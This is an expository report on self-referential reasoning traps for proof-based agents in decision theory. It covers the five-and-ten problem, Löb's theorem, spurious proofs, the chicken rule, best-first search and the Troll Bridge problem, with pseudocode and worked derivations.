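# Whether loosening an agent's logic protects it from self-referential reasoning traps

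## How an agent can be trapped by proofs about itself

The five-and-ten problem is a test case in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, but not both, and its utility is the amount of money it gets. Obviously it should take the ten. The problem is hard only for a program that has access to its own source code, treats itself as part of the world, and chooses by proving theorems about what follows from each action. Such a program can take the five without making a logical error. It proves that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. That statement is true because the program does not take the ten, and an "if ... then" statement with a false first half is true regardless of its second half.

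*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the environment it reasons about, compares this agent with a person. Someone who knows they will take the ten can still ask what would happen if they took the five, and may reach an absurd answer, such as that they would have to be blind. The absurd answer does no harm, because the person takes the ten anyway. The formal agent can instead take the five because of an absurd belief about the ten, and more thinking does not correct the mistake. This toy example is useful because the agent has all the relevant information and only has to pick the larger sum, so the fault must lie in how it reasons about its own actions.

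The bad belief is stable because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Much of the work on the problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, explained that the institute was interested in the theorem because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

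### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and one can code strings as numbers, so PA can also state and prove facts about programs and about its own proofs. Logicians write □X for the arithmetical statement that X is provable in PA. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lists three properties of □ that do the work in what follows:

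- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- PA proves □A → □□A, which is the first property carried out inside PA.

PA is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. Its consistency can be written as the arithmetical statement ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this statement unless PA is inconsistent.

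Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □A → A (if A is provable in PA, then A is true), then PA proves A. PA therefore cannot prove □A → A for every sentence A unless PA is inconsistent.

The proof resembles a paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then, by what it states, Santa Claus exists. So if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, which we have therefore established, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument puts provability, which arithmetic can express, in the place of truth, which it cannot. Assume that PA proves □A → A. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "□S → A". Now reason inside PA:

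1. Suppose S is provable. Then the equivalent sentence □S → A is provable too.
2. □S is also provable, because PA can verify a proof of S once there is one.
3. Steps 1 and 2 combine into a proof of A. So □S implies □A.
4. By the assumption, □A implies A. So □S implies A.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to S, so PA has now proved S. Hence it proves □S, and from step 4 it proves A.

The proof that Santa Claus exists fails in PA because step 4 needs □A → A, which PA does not prove in general. Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and therefore ⊥.

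An agent that acts on proofs can easily satisfy the assumption of Löb's theorem, since its action can make the proved sentence true. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a post on LessWrong, contains about the smallest example. An agent chooses between drinking coffee, with utility 1, and suicide, with utility −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. Let K be "the agent kills itself". The rule guarantees □K → K, and PA can prove this from the source code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves K, and the agent kills itself. Nobody would write such a rule on purpose, but a much more sensible-looking rule can contain the same flaw.

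### Deriving the wrong choice

A proof-based agent searches for proofs of "if I take this action, I get this utility" and takes the action with the highest proved utility. The version below follows Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), with the payoffs of the two bills filled in. U is the world and A is the agent, and each can refer to the other's code.

```
U():
    if A() = 5:   return 5
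    if A() = 10:  return 10

A():
    for each action a in (5, 10):
        for each utility u in (0, 5, 10):
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                value[a] := u
                go on to the next action
    return the action with the higher value (5 if they tie)
```

No ordinary program can determine, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every such question correctly, so the agent learns of a proof whenever one exists.

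The code looks harmless. From the two lines of U, PA easily proves that taking 5 gives 5 and that taking 10 gives 10, and one would expect the agent to take the ten on the strength of that. But consider another sentence:

X: (A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

PA proves each of these lines:

1. □X → value[10] = 0. A proof of X contains a proof of its second half, and 0 is the first utility that the agent tests for the ten.
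2. □X → A() = 5. The value of the five is at least 0, and a tie goes to the five.
3. A() = 5 → U() = 5. This is how U works.
4. A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0). An agent that returns 5 does not return 10, so the conditional in brackets has a false first half and is true.
5. A() = 5 → X, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □X → X, from lines 2 and 5.
7. X, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves X. The oracle confirms that PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0", so the agent values the ten at 0 and returns 5. X is then true, as PA proved. Benson-Tilsen's derivation applies Löb's theorem to "A() = 5" instead of X, but the mechanism is the same.

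Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of the second half of X a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a certain payoff, where the conclusion holds only because the agent will not take that action. PA also proves that taking the ten gives 10, but the agent stopped searching once it found the proof that taking it gives 0. The two results do not contradict each other, since together they imply that the agent does not take the ten, which is correct.

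The error is in translating the agent's question into logic. Before choosing, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the ten, and the arrow in "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is too weak to express that. Once PA proves that the agent will not take an action, it can prove a conditional assigning that action any payoff. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) called such conditionals "silly" and admitted that the bigger problem was saying exactly how a silly one differs from a serious one. An agent that acts on a silly conditional can also make it true, by not taking the action in its first half.

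### Does the derivation beg the question?

Readers tend to object to the step from "X is provable" to "the agent takes 5". *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another LessWrong post, presents this objection as a dilemma. If the agent acts on whichever comparison of the two actions it proves first, then the existence of a proof of X doesn't settle which action it takes, because a proof that favours the ten might come earlier in the search, and PA would have to rule this out. If the agent instead looks for X in particular, then its designer has made it take the five dollars from the start, and the result is not very interesting.

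The complaint is half right, because the step does need information about the order of the search, and Benson-Tilsen marks the places in the derivation that depend on it. In the code above, the agent tests 0 before 10 and breaks ties in favor of the five. If it tested 10 first, it would immediately give the ten a value of 10 and take it. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type with a fixed rule for ties, the only things that matter about each action are its true payoff and the first payoff the agent tests for it.

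X is not hard-coded into the agent, and the agent does not search for it. The agent counts upwards from zero, compares the results, and favors a smaller bill over a larger one only when their values tie. The derivation also does not assume that X is provable. Lines 1 to 6 establish only what would follow if X were provable, and X then follows by Löb's theorem.

A sharper version of the worry is that the argument might work equally well for the ten, which would make PA inconsistent. Jozdien and Eigil Rischel, two readers of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), raised this against a simpler agent that appears there and in *Embedded Agency*. This agent spends some time searching for a proof that taking the five gives x and taking the ten gives y, with x greater than y. It takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. The Löbian argument for the five needs only the fact that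 a proof in favour of the five makes the agent take it. To work for the ten, the argument would need the fact that a proof in favour of the ten guarantees that the agent finds no proof in favour of the five. That is a claim that something is unprovable, and PA cannot prove such a claim without proving its own consistency. Rischel accepted that the mirror-image argument fails for this reason after an exchange with another commenter, Gurkenglas.

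So the asymmetry comes from the agent's code, as Demski told Jozdien, but Demski did not think this made the example harmless. Every proof search has to go in some order, and people who build theorem provers do not usually ask how that order might affect which theorems are true. Demski told another reader that somebody had once seriously proposed something like the faulty code. Demski seems to have meant this as a warning about design, which is the right way to treat the example, because plenty of proof-based agents take the ten, but a programmer who has never heard of spurious proofs would not see how they differ from the ones that take the five.

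### Feeding an agent a bad proof

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) showed that an agent can still be trapped when it is separate from its proof search and checks every proof it receives. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, but the example does not depend on the details of the theory. Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten such agents, and supplied the formal example others had asked for.

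```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5
    return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
            A(Q()) = a → U() = u,  and
            A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u:
        return a
    otherwise choose in some other way
```

The agent A receives a proof P and acts on it only if P is valid and shows that some action a is the best available. A separate function Q has to produce the proof, because P could never be long enough to contain statements about A(P), and so about itself.

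Action 1 is the worse choice, with a payoff of 5 instead of 10. Let Y be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". Slepnev defines Q as the program that searches all possible proofs until it finds a proof of Y, then returns that proof. If Y is provable, Q finds a proof, and the agent verifies it and returns 1. The first half of Y is then true by the code of U, and the second half is vacuously true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □Y → Y, and by Löb's theorem it proves Y. The agent therefore receives a proof that action 1 is optimal, verifies it, and gets 5.

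This case also answers the complaint about hard-coding, because someone other than the agent's designer built the search for one particular sentence. The agent's own rule, to act on any valid proof that an action is best, looks very cautious. Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot safely use just any source of valid proofs, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

An agent can also fall into this trap without anyone intending it. Suppose that U runs a long, complicated computation before it returns the 10. The genuine proof that action 2 is best must work through that computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof for action 1 ignores that branch and stays about as short as it was. An agent that saves effort by starting with the actions likely to have shorter proofs may then find the spurious proof first. Demski and Garrabrant likewise note that searching for short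 proofs first works in the plain five-and-ten problem but can fail when the world is replaced with an equivalent one that is harder to predict. Slepnev noted that if the complicated branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly, but for a spurious reason.

### Shorter searches and less certainty

Real programs have no oracles, but limiting the length of proofs does not break the loop, at least once the limit is generous. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for limited searches. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose the system proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

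Critch's theorem applies to the agent that takes the ten by default, with its proof search limited to k characters. Let Xₖ be the sentence X for that agent. A proof of Xₖ within the limit makes the agent take the five, which makes Xₖ true, so the theorem's condition holds. There is then one general proof that covers all large k, and adapting it to a particular k takes little more than writing the number down, which requires roughly log k characters. For large k the adapted proof fits within the limit, so the agent finds it and takes five dollars, whereas an agent with a tiny limit proves nothing and takes ten.

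In Critch's own example, the same effect is useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate. For large k, two FairBots cooperate with each other, by a proof that is self-fulfilling in the way the proof of X is. This is surprising because each program seems bound to wait for the other until both searches run out. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them answered wrongly at first. Banning all self-fulfilling proofs would rule out some that are worth having.

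An agent that knows its source code perfectly may still be unsure of its hardware, but this uncertainty does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent which is 95% certain of facing the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. Uncertainty does keep conditional probabilities defined. The probability of an outcome given an action is calculated by dividing by the probability of the action, which gives 0/0 if the agent is sure not to take it. But a defined probability can still mislead the agent. Suppose an agent nearly always goes left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

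The most developed account of uncertainty about logic itself is the logical inductor, introduced by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues in *Logical Induction* (2016). It treats each logical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price each day is the sentence's probability that day. A deductive process gradually publishes theorems while traders, which are strategies that a computer can run reasonably fast, buy and sell shares. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This relaxes the older requirement that a rational agent never accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. Only an agent that knew every logical truth could meet that requirement. A logical inductor can assign sensible probabilities to sentences before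 they are proved or disproved. For example, if nobody has an efficient way to predict the late digits of π, it learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. It does not make decisions, however, so an agent built on one must still work out what to expect from each action. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant found that these expectations can fail too, and regarded spurious proofs as another manifestation of the same problem.

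Most proposed remedies therefore interfere with the link between proof and choice. Under the chicken rule, the agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take, although in the Troll Bridge problem this rule creates another trap. Other proposals make the agent experiment occasionally, or limit how much the traders inside a logical inductor can stake. These remedies share a deliberate gap between what the agent's logic proves and what the agent believes or does, which this report calls looseness. Does looseness keep valid proofs about an agent from steering it into bad choices, and what does the agent lose by it? Where it works, is there a principled reason, or has the designer only blocked the one bad proof that someone noticed?

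## The chicken rule: acting against any proof of one's own choice

The oldest of these remedies is a single clause of code. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on updateless decision theory with Slepnev, stated the idea in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Later that year, Slepnev built it into the agent of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which checks for such proofs before weighing any payoffs. He called this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

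With the clause added, the agent from the five-and-ten problem starts like this:

```
A():
    for each action a in (10, 5):
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a":   return a
    (then value the two bills and choose between them, as before)
```

The clause never fires, though it looks self-destructive because an agent that proved it would not burn its money would have to burn it. Suppose PA proves "A() ≠ 10". The oracle confirms that a proof exists, so the agent returns 10, and PA has proved something false. But PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, so no such proof exists. The same argument works for the five.

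Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make PA inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader, Misha, objected. The original wording was correct for the action the agent checks first (the ten). If PA proves "A() ≠ 10", it can also prove that the agent finds this proof and returns 10, so PA is inconsistent. For the five, PA would also have to prove that the agent found no proof about the ten, and a consistent PA cannot prove that anything is unprovable. Ruling out a proof of "A() ≠ 5" requires assuming that PA stays consistent when its own consistency is added as an axiom. Hardly any mathematician doubts this, but PA cannot prove it, so the agent cannot prove that it will never use the chicken rule.

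The derivation that led the agent to the five now fails at its first two lines, where a proof of the bad sentence X led the agent to value the ten at 0 and so take the five. Suppose X is provable. Taking the ten gives 0 by the second half of X and 10 by the code of U. Together these prove that the agent does not take the ten, so the clause makes the agent take the ten before valuing either bill. PA can no longer prove "if X is provable, the agent takes the five". Without that line it cannot prove "if X is provable, X is true" either, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

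Every other spurious proof of a payoff fails for the same reason. A false payoff for an action, combined with the true one, would prove that the agent doesn't take that action, and PA doesn't prove this for any of the agent's actions. So PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill, and the agent takes the ten. The clause would also protect against the bad proof that Slepnev later gave an agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, because that proof, together with the world's code, implies that the agent doesn't take the better action.

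Slepnev's test case was Newcomb's problem. One box always holds $1,000, and a second box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects the agent to take the second box alone. The agent with the clause takes the second box alone and gets the million. The proof requires only that PA can prove a payoff for each action, so it isn't specific to Newcomb's problem. An earlier version of the agent relied on a limit on proof length, which Slepnev disliked because nothing in the decision problem determined what the limit should be.

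### Why a gentler search order is not enough

The faulty agent took the five because it tested payoffs in an unlucky order, so a better order might make the clause unnecessary. Benson-Tilsen worked out when this works for an agent that keeps its oracle and acts in a transparent world, where PA can prove the actual payoff of each action. The analysis also assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that PA can prove in what order the agent tests payoffs.

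Each action has a true payoff, u, and a first payoff that the agent tests for it, f. PA can prove a false payoff for an action only if it refutes the action, in which case it proves every payoff for that action, including f. The agent therefore values an action at f if PA refutes it and at u otherwise.

One action dominates another if its u and its f are both higher than the other's f (the agent's rule for ties decides when two numbers are equal). Suppose PA refuted the dominated action. The agent would then value that action at its f, and would value the dominating action higher whether or not PA refuted that one too, so it would not take the dominated action. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA refutes the dominated action.

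An action is safe if it dominates every action with a better actual outcome, and no action with a worse one dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it. With only two actions, the agent therefore takes the better one unless the worse one dominates it.

Suppose the two bills have true payoffs of u = 5 and u = 10, and the agent first tests the values f = 5 for the five and f = 0 for the ten. The five's u and f are both above the ten's f, so the five dominates the ten. This makes the five the safe action, and the agent takes it. If both first-tested values are instead infinity, the five no longer dominates the ten, because its true payoff would have to be above infinity. The ten is then the safe action, and the agent takes it.

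Testing for infinite value first is another form of the chicken rule. No action has infinite value, so PA can prove that one does only by proving that the agent won't take it. The agent would then rank that action above any with finite value.

Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that no weaker order guarantees the best result to an agent that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs. For every action, the agent must first test infinity, or the highest possible payoff if there is one. For example, suppose the lowest first-tested value is 3, for action a. If another action b has a true payoff of 4, then b dominates a, and the agent never takes a, even if a's payoff is 100. A designer who already knew the payoffs could choose a milder order that works, but would have little need for the agent. The abstract that MIRI published with the paper in October 2014 limits the result to "this class of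 simple agents".

### Searching from the best outcome down

Nesov later remarked that an agent formulated in provability logic does not need the chicken rule. This is consistent with the corollary, because the formulation uses the corollary's second option.

Provability logic keeps the rules for □ and for words such as "and" and "if", and drops the rest of arithmetic. A computer can decide every formula in it, so one can calculate an agent's choice without an imaginary oracle. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* gives a version of the agent in this logic, and *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a 2015 tutorial, shows how to translate code into formulas. In the tutorial's example, the first action yields 10 and the second yields 5. Write T for "the agent takes the first action" and W for "the payoff is 10". The code of the world gives W ↔ T. The agent takes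 the first action if it can prove that doing so yields 10, and otherwise ends up taking the second, which gives T ↔ □(T → W). Since W and T are equivalent, T → W amounts to T → T, which is trivially provable. So T is true, and the agent gets 10.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the general algorithm. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it goes through its actions and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If there is none, it moves on to the next outcome. Suppose PA refuted some action a, meaning it proved that the agent would not take a. Then PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome, because a refuted action provably leads to anything, and the agent would stop in the first round. Since it could not take a, it would take another action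 that provably leads to the best outcome, and it would really get that outcome. So either the agent does as well as possible, or PA refutes none of its actions and every payoff PA proves is genuine.

In Benson-Tilsen's terms, this agent tests the highest possible payoff first for every action, which the corollary permits. The agent favors any action that PA refutes, because such an action seems to lead to the best outcome. The search order therefore has the effect of the chicken rule without a separate clause in the code. If payoffs have no upper limit, there is no best outcome to start from, so the agent needs the explicit clause or its equivalent, infinity.

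The two versions still differ in what PA can prove about the agent. In the tutorial's example, PA proves that the agent takes the action worth 10, and therefore that it does not take the other action. PA then also proves "if the agent takes the other action, it gets 10". This spurious proof is harmless because the agent has already found an action that really gives it 10. With the explicit clause, PA could not have proved which action the agent takes.

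Both versions do well on problems where the payoff provably depends only on the action, but they sometimes need more than PA. For example, if a problem rewards the first action when PA is consistent and the second when it is not, PA cannot determine the payoff of either. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that it is enough to add an axiom that PA does not prove a contradiction, does not prove that it proves one, and so on to a sufficient depth for the problem. The agent then gets the best available payoff, and Fallenstein checked that this holds with the chicken rule as well as with the best-first search.

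The best-first search works only for an agent judging its own actions, because an agent can defy a proof about itself but cannot make another program do so. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs Low, where High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. If the algorithm tests Med before High, it answers that Med is this program's best action, because PA proves that the program does not output Med, and therefore that Med would yield 3.

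### Losing self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen was not wholly satisfied with the chicken rule, because an agent that uses it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge deliberately. PA can never prove what the agent will choose, even when the choice is obvious to an outsider. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the rule blocks only proofs of the choice itself, and conditional statements can remain provable. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent needs to know "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates", but not that it will cooperate.

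Other agents lose that knowledge too, which can prevent cooperation. If both programs use PA, FairBot can never prove that an opponent with the explicit clause will cooperate, since that would also prove that the opponent does not defect. FairBot therefore always defects against such an agent, which misses out on the cooperation that two FairBots achieve.

Benson-Tilsen replies that the loss may be unavoidable for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The corollary is some evidence for this, and Benson-Tilsen took it as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic instead. The chicken rule is hard to adapt to these agents, because it would have to be triggered by a probability of zero, or close to zero, rather than by a proof.

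A more awkward question is whether the agent would keep the clause if it could edit its own code. Under some decision theories, an agent would rewrite itself to stop following the theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, and that will soon play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Once the copy exists, the theory recommends defecting, and each player gets 1. Before the copying, it recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because each player then gets 2.

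Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether the chicken rule passes the test, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. A designer who trusts PA knows that the rule never fires. An agent that reasons only in PA can't know this, so it must allow that the rule might make it take a bad action. Suppose the agent is choosing the code for a successor that will face the five-and-ten problem with the unlucky search order. PA proves that a successor without the rule gets $5, but not that a successor with the rule gets $10, because proving that would amount to proving that the successor does not take the five. The rule would earn the successor $5 more, but the agent can't establish this just by proving what each successor would earn.

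### Proofs that go through a correlated fact

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that a spurious proof need not mention the agent's choice until its last step. Suppose an agent pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time. Someone might prove from scans of its brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will take the five. If it took the ten, it would picture a 10 as well as the 5, which is impossible, and any payoff follows from an impossibility. The agent never proved that it would not take the ten, so the chicken rule supposedly does not apply. One commenter dismissed the picturing as a mental quirk, but the post also gives a version with a perfect predictor, where a proof about the prediction replaces the proof about the picture.

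This objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If PA proves that the agent pictures a 5, and that taking the ten would mean picturing only a 10, then PA also proves that the agent does not take the ten. The chicken rule would make the agent take the ten because such a proof exists, whether or not the agent had already written it down. PA would then have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, it cannot prove that this agent will picture a 5.

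An agent with a limited search is more vulnerable to spurious proofs, because it might find the spurious payoff and stop before it reaches the refutation. It can reduce this risk by searching for refutations among longer proofs than it uses for payoffs. If the genuine proof of an action's payoff has length L, and a spurious proof for the same action is no longer than that, then joining the two gives a refutation only a little longer than 2L. An agent that checks for refutations up to that length before it acts is safe from such spurious proofs. But its designer has to know L in advance, which means knowing roughly how hard the problem is.

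The post's broader complaint is harder to answer. It calls the rule a "hack" that rules out one contradiction without defining what would happen if the agent did something else. The rule does ensure that the agent can assume any of its actions without contradicting PA, but it doesn't ensure that the agent then reaches sensible conclusions about the action it assumes.

### How the rule distorts the alternatives

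A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but there are also nonstandard models, which contain numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. PA proves exactly those sentences that are true in every model. So if PA cannot prove that the agent won't take an action, there is some model in which the agent takes it. When the agent looks for a proof of "if I take the five, I get 5", it is in effect checking whether it gets 5 in every model in which it takes the five.

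The agent actually takes the ten, so any model in which it takes the five must be nonstandard. PA codes proofs as numbers, and a nonstandard number in such a model can meet the arithmetical definition of "a proof that the agent does not take the five", even though no real proof exists. In that model, the chicken rule then makes the agent take the five. The agent therefore judges the action it rejects by models in which it takes that action in response to a supposed proof that it won't. This does no harm in the plain five-and-ten problem, because the five pays 5 whatever the reason for taking it.

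Two such agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they check their actions in the same order, but not if their orders differ. Suppose exploiting a cooperator pays 5 and being exploited pays 0. In some nonstandard models PA counts as inconsistent, so every sentence has a "proof", and each agent takes whichever action it checks first. If the first agent checks defection first and the second checks cooperation first, then in these models the first defects and gets 5, while the second cooperates and gets 0. A provable payoff has to be right in every model, so the first agent could prove only a payoff of 5 for defecting, and the second could prove only a payoff of 0 for cooperating. But the second agent will not cooperate for 0, so the first cannot really get 5. The first agent therefore cannot complete its list of payoffs, and Slepnev's code stops without choosing.

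A small change to the five-and-ten problem makes the agent choose wrongly with no such breakdown. The five still pays 5. The ten pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it pays 0. Any agent that actually takes the ten gets 10, since PA proves no falsehoods. An agent with the chicken rule takes the five. Let Z be the sentence "if the agent takes the ten, PA proves that it does not", and suppose that Z is provable. PA then also proves that taking the ten gives 0. There are three cases:

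- The clause fires for the ten. Then PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, so Z is true.
- The clause fires for the five. The agent takes the five, and Z is true because its first half is false.
- The clause does not fire. The agent values the ten at 0 and the five at 5, and takes the five. Z is again true because its first half is false.

So if Z is provable, it is true. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves Z. The agent concludes that the ten is worthless and takes the five. The best-first search, which has no explicit clause, makes the same mistake.

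This problem is arguably unfair, since the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on what the agent does, and every agent fails some problem designed to punish it in particular. But in the usual problem of that kind, the punished agent would have done no better by choosing differently, whereas here it could have taken the ten. The agent also gets no warning, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, which normally means the chicken rule has worked. An agent that uses a stronger system than PA escapes this particular problem, but one can rebuild the problem with payoffs that depend on proofs in the stronger system. The Troll Bridge problem relies on the same weakness, with a bridge that blows up when the agent crosses it for a bad reason.

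## Troll Bridge: a problem the chicken rule creates

An agent has to decide whether to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely gives a utility of 10 and staying off the bridge gives 0, but if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, found the result behind this problem, and Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) is the standard exposition. Demski thought the troll story came from Benson-Tilsen, but was not sure.

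For an agent that chooses by proofs in PA, a proof from an inconsistent system is about the worst possible reason to cross, since an inconsistent system proves everything. So this troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA proves a contradiction:   return -10
    if A() = cross:                                 return 10
    return 0

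A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10":   return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10":    return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0":    return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0":     return stay
    return stay
```

This is the best-first search, so the chicken rule is implicit in the order of the tests.

PA is consistent, so the troll never does anything, and a program that simply returned "cross" would get 10. The agent above stays off the bridge and gets 0. This is understandable, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Strangely, though, the agent also proves that crossing gives −10.

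### The proof

Let B be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10". The following argument takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives 10 or that crossing gives 0.
3. Either payoff contradicts the −10 in B, which PA also proves. So PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA therefore also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the first half is false. PA can verify that this proof exists, and can see from the code that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
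5. By steps 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. So if B is provable, then the agent gets −10 if it crosses. In symbols, this is □B → B.
7. By Löb's theorem, B.

The chicken rule causes the problem in step 4. A refutation of crossing would otherwise only mean that the agent stays off the bridge, but under the rule it also makes the agent cross, so PA is inconsistent. Demski's post goes straight from step 3 to the inconsistency, so readers had to work out step 4 for themselves.

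Since PA proves B, the agent could cross only if PA also proved that crossing gives 10 or 0. By steps 3 and 4, PA would then be inconsistent. The search therefore continues to the fourth test, where PA proves that staying gives 0, and the agent stays.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher who commented on the post, found a gap in the original version of the proof. Demski had applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, going from "if S, then □B → B" to "if S, then B", where S is "the agent crosses". Löb's theorem does not allow this, because it applies only when PA proves □B → B outright. If S were instead the sentence □B → B itself, PA would trivially prove "if S, then □B → B", and the same step would give "if □B → B, then B" for every sentence B. When B is a contradiction, this is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency.

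Armstrong asked whether anyone could fix the gap. The version above fixes it by dropping the assumption in step 6, before using the theorem. This works because B already begins with "if the agent crosses", so the assumption becomes part of B.

Armstrong also suspected that the result depended on the agent's last line. If that line returned "cross", the agent could cross without proving anything, and step 2 would fail. The change makes no difference for the agent above, because the search always ends by the fourth test and PA can prove this. Armstrong accepted a similar reply from Demski about a general search that tests every payoff from highest to lowest.

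An agent with a shorter proof search might reach the last line of its program, where it acts by default. To cover this case, Demski has the troll also blow up the bridge if the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer reasons as if crossing made PA inconsistent, but a circular argument still leads it to reject crossing. Demski adds that it would already be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only when its programmer happened to pick the right default.

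### Proof length and what would happen

Eisenstat's result began as a counterexample to a conjecture Garrabrant made at a MIRI workshop about logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if a program did something it provably does not do. Soares and Fallenstein call them counterpossibles because their first half is logically impossible. PA proves the absurd ones as well as the sensible ones, so Garrabrant proposed comparing the lengths of the proofs. Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if X, then Y" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if X, then not Y", then Y would really happen if X were true.

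This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. The proof that taking the ten gives 10 needs only one line of the world's code, while the proof that it gives 0 has to involve the agent's choice. Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" and "what would really happen" undefined, and offered the conjecture as a sufficient condition instead of a definition. Most people at the workshop expected to refute it quickly. After many failed attempts, they started calling it "the Trolljecture".

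Demski describes proof-length counterfactuals as a generalization of the chicken rule. The chicken rule ensures that PA cannot refute any action, whereas the conjecture allows refutations that are long enough.

Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a world much like Troll Bridge. Action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always gives 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so gives 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

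PA proves that action 1 gives 0. Suppose, inside PA, that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA is consistent, and the agent must have found a proof that action 1 gives 10. PA can verify that the agent finds this proof, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 and therefore gets 10. But the agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts the supposition.

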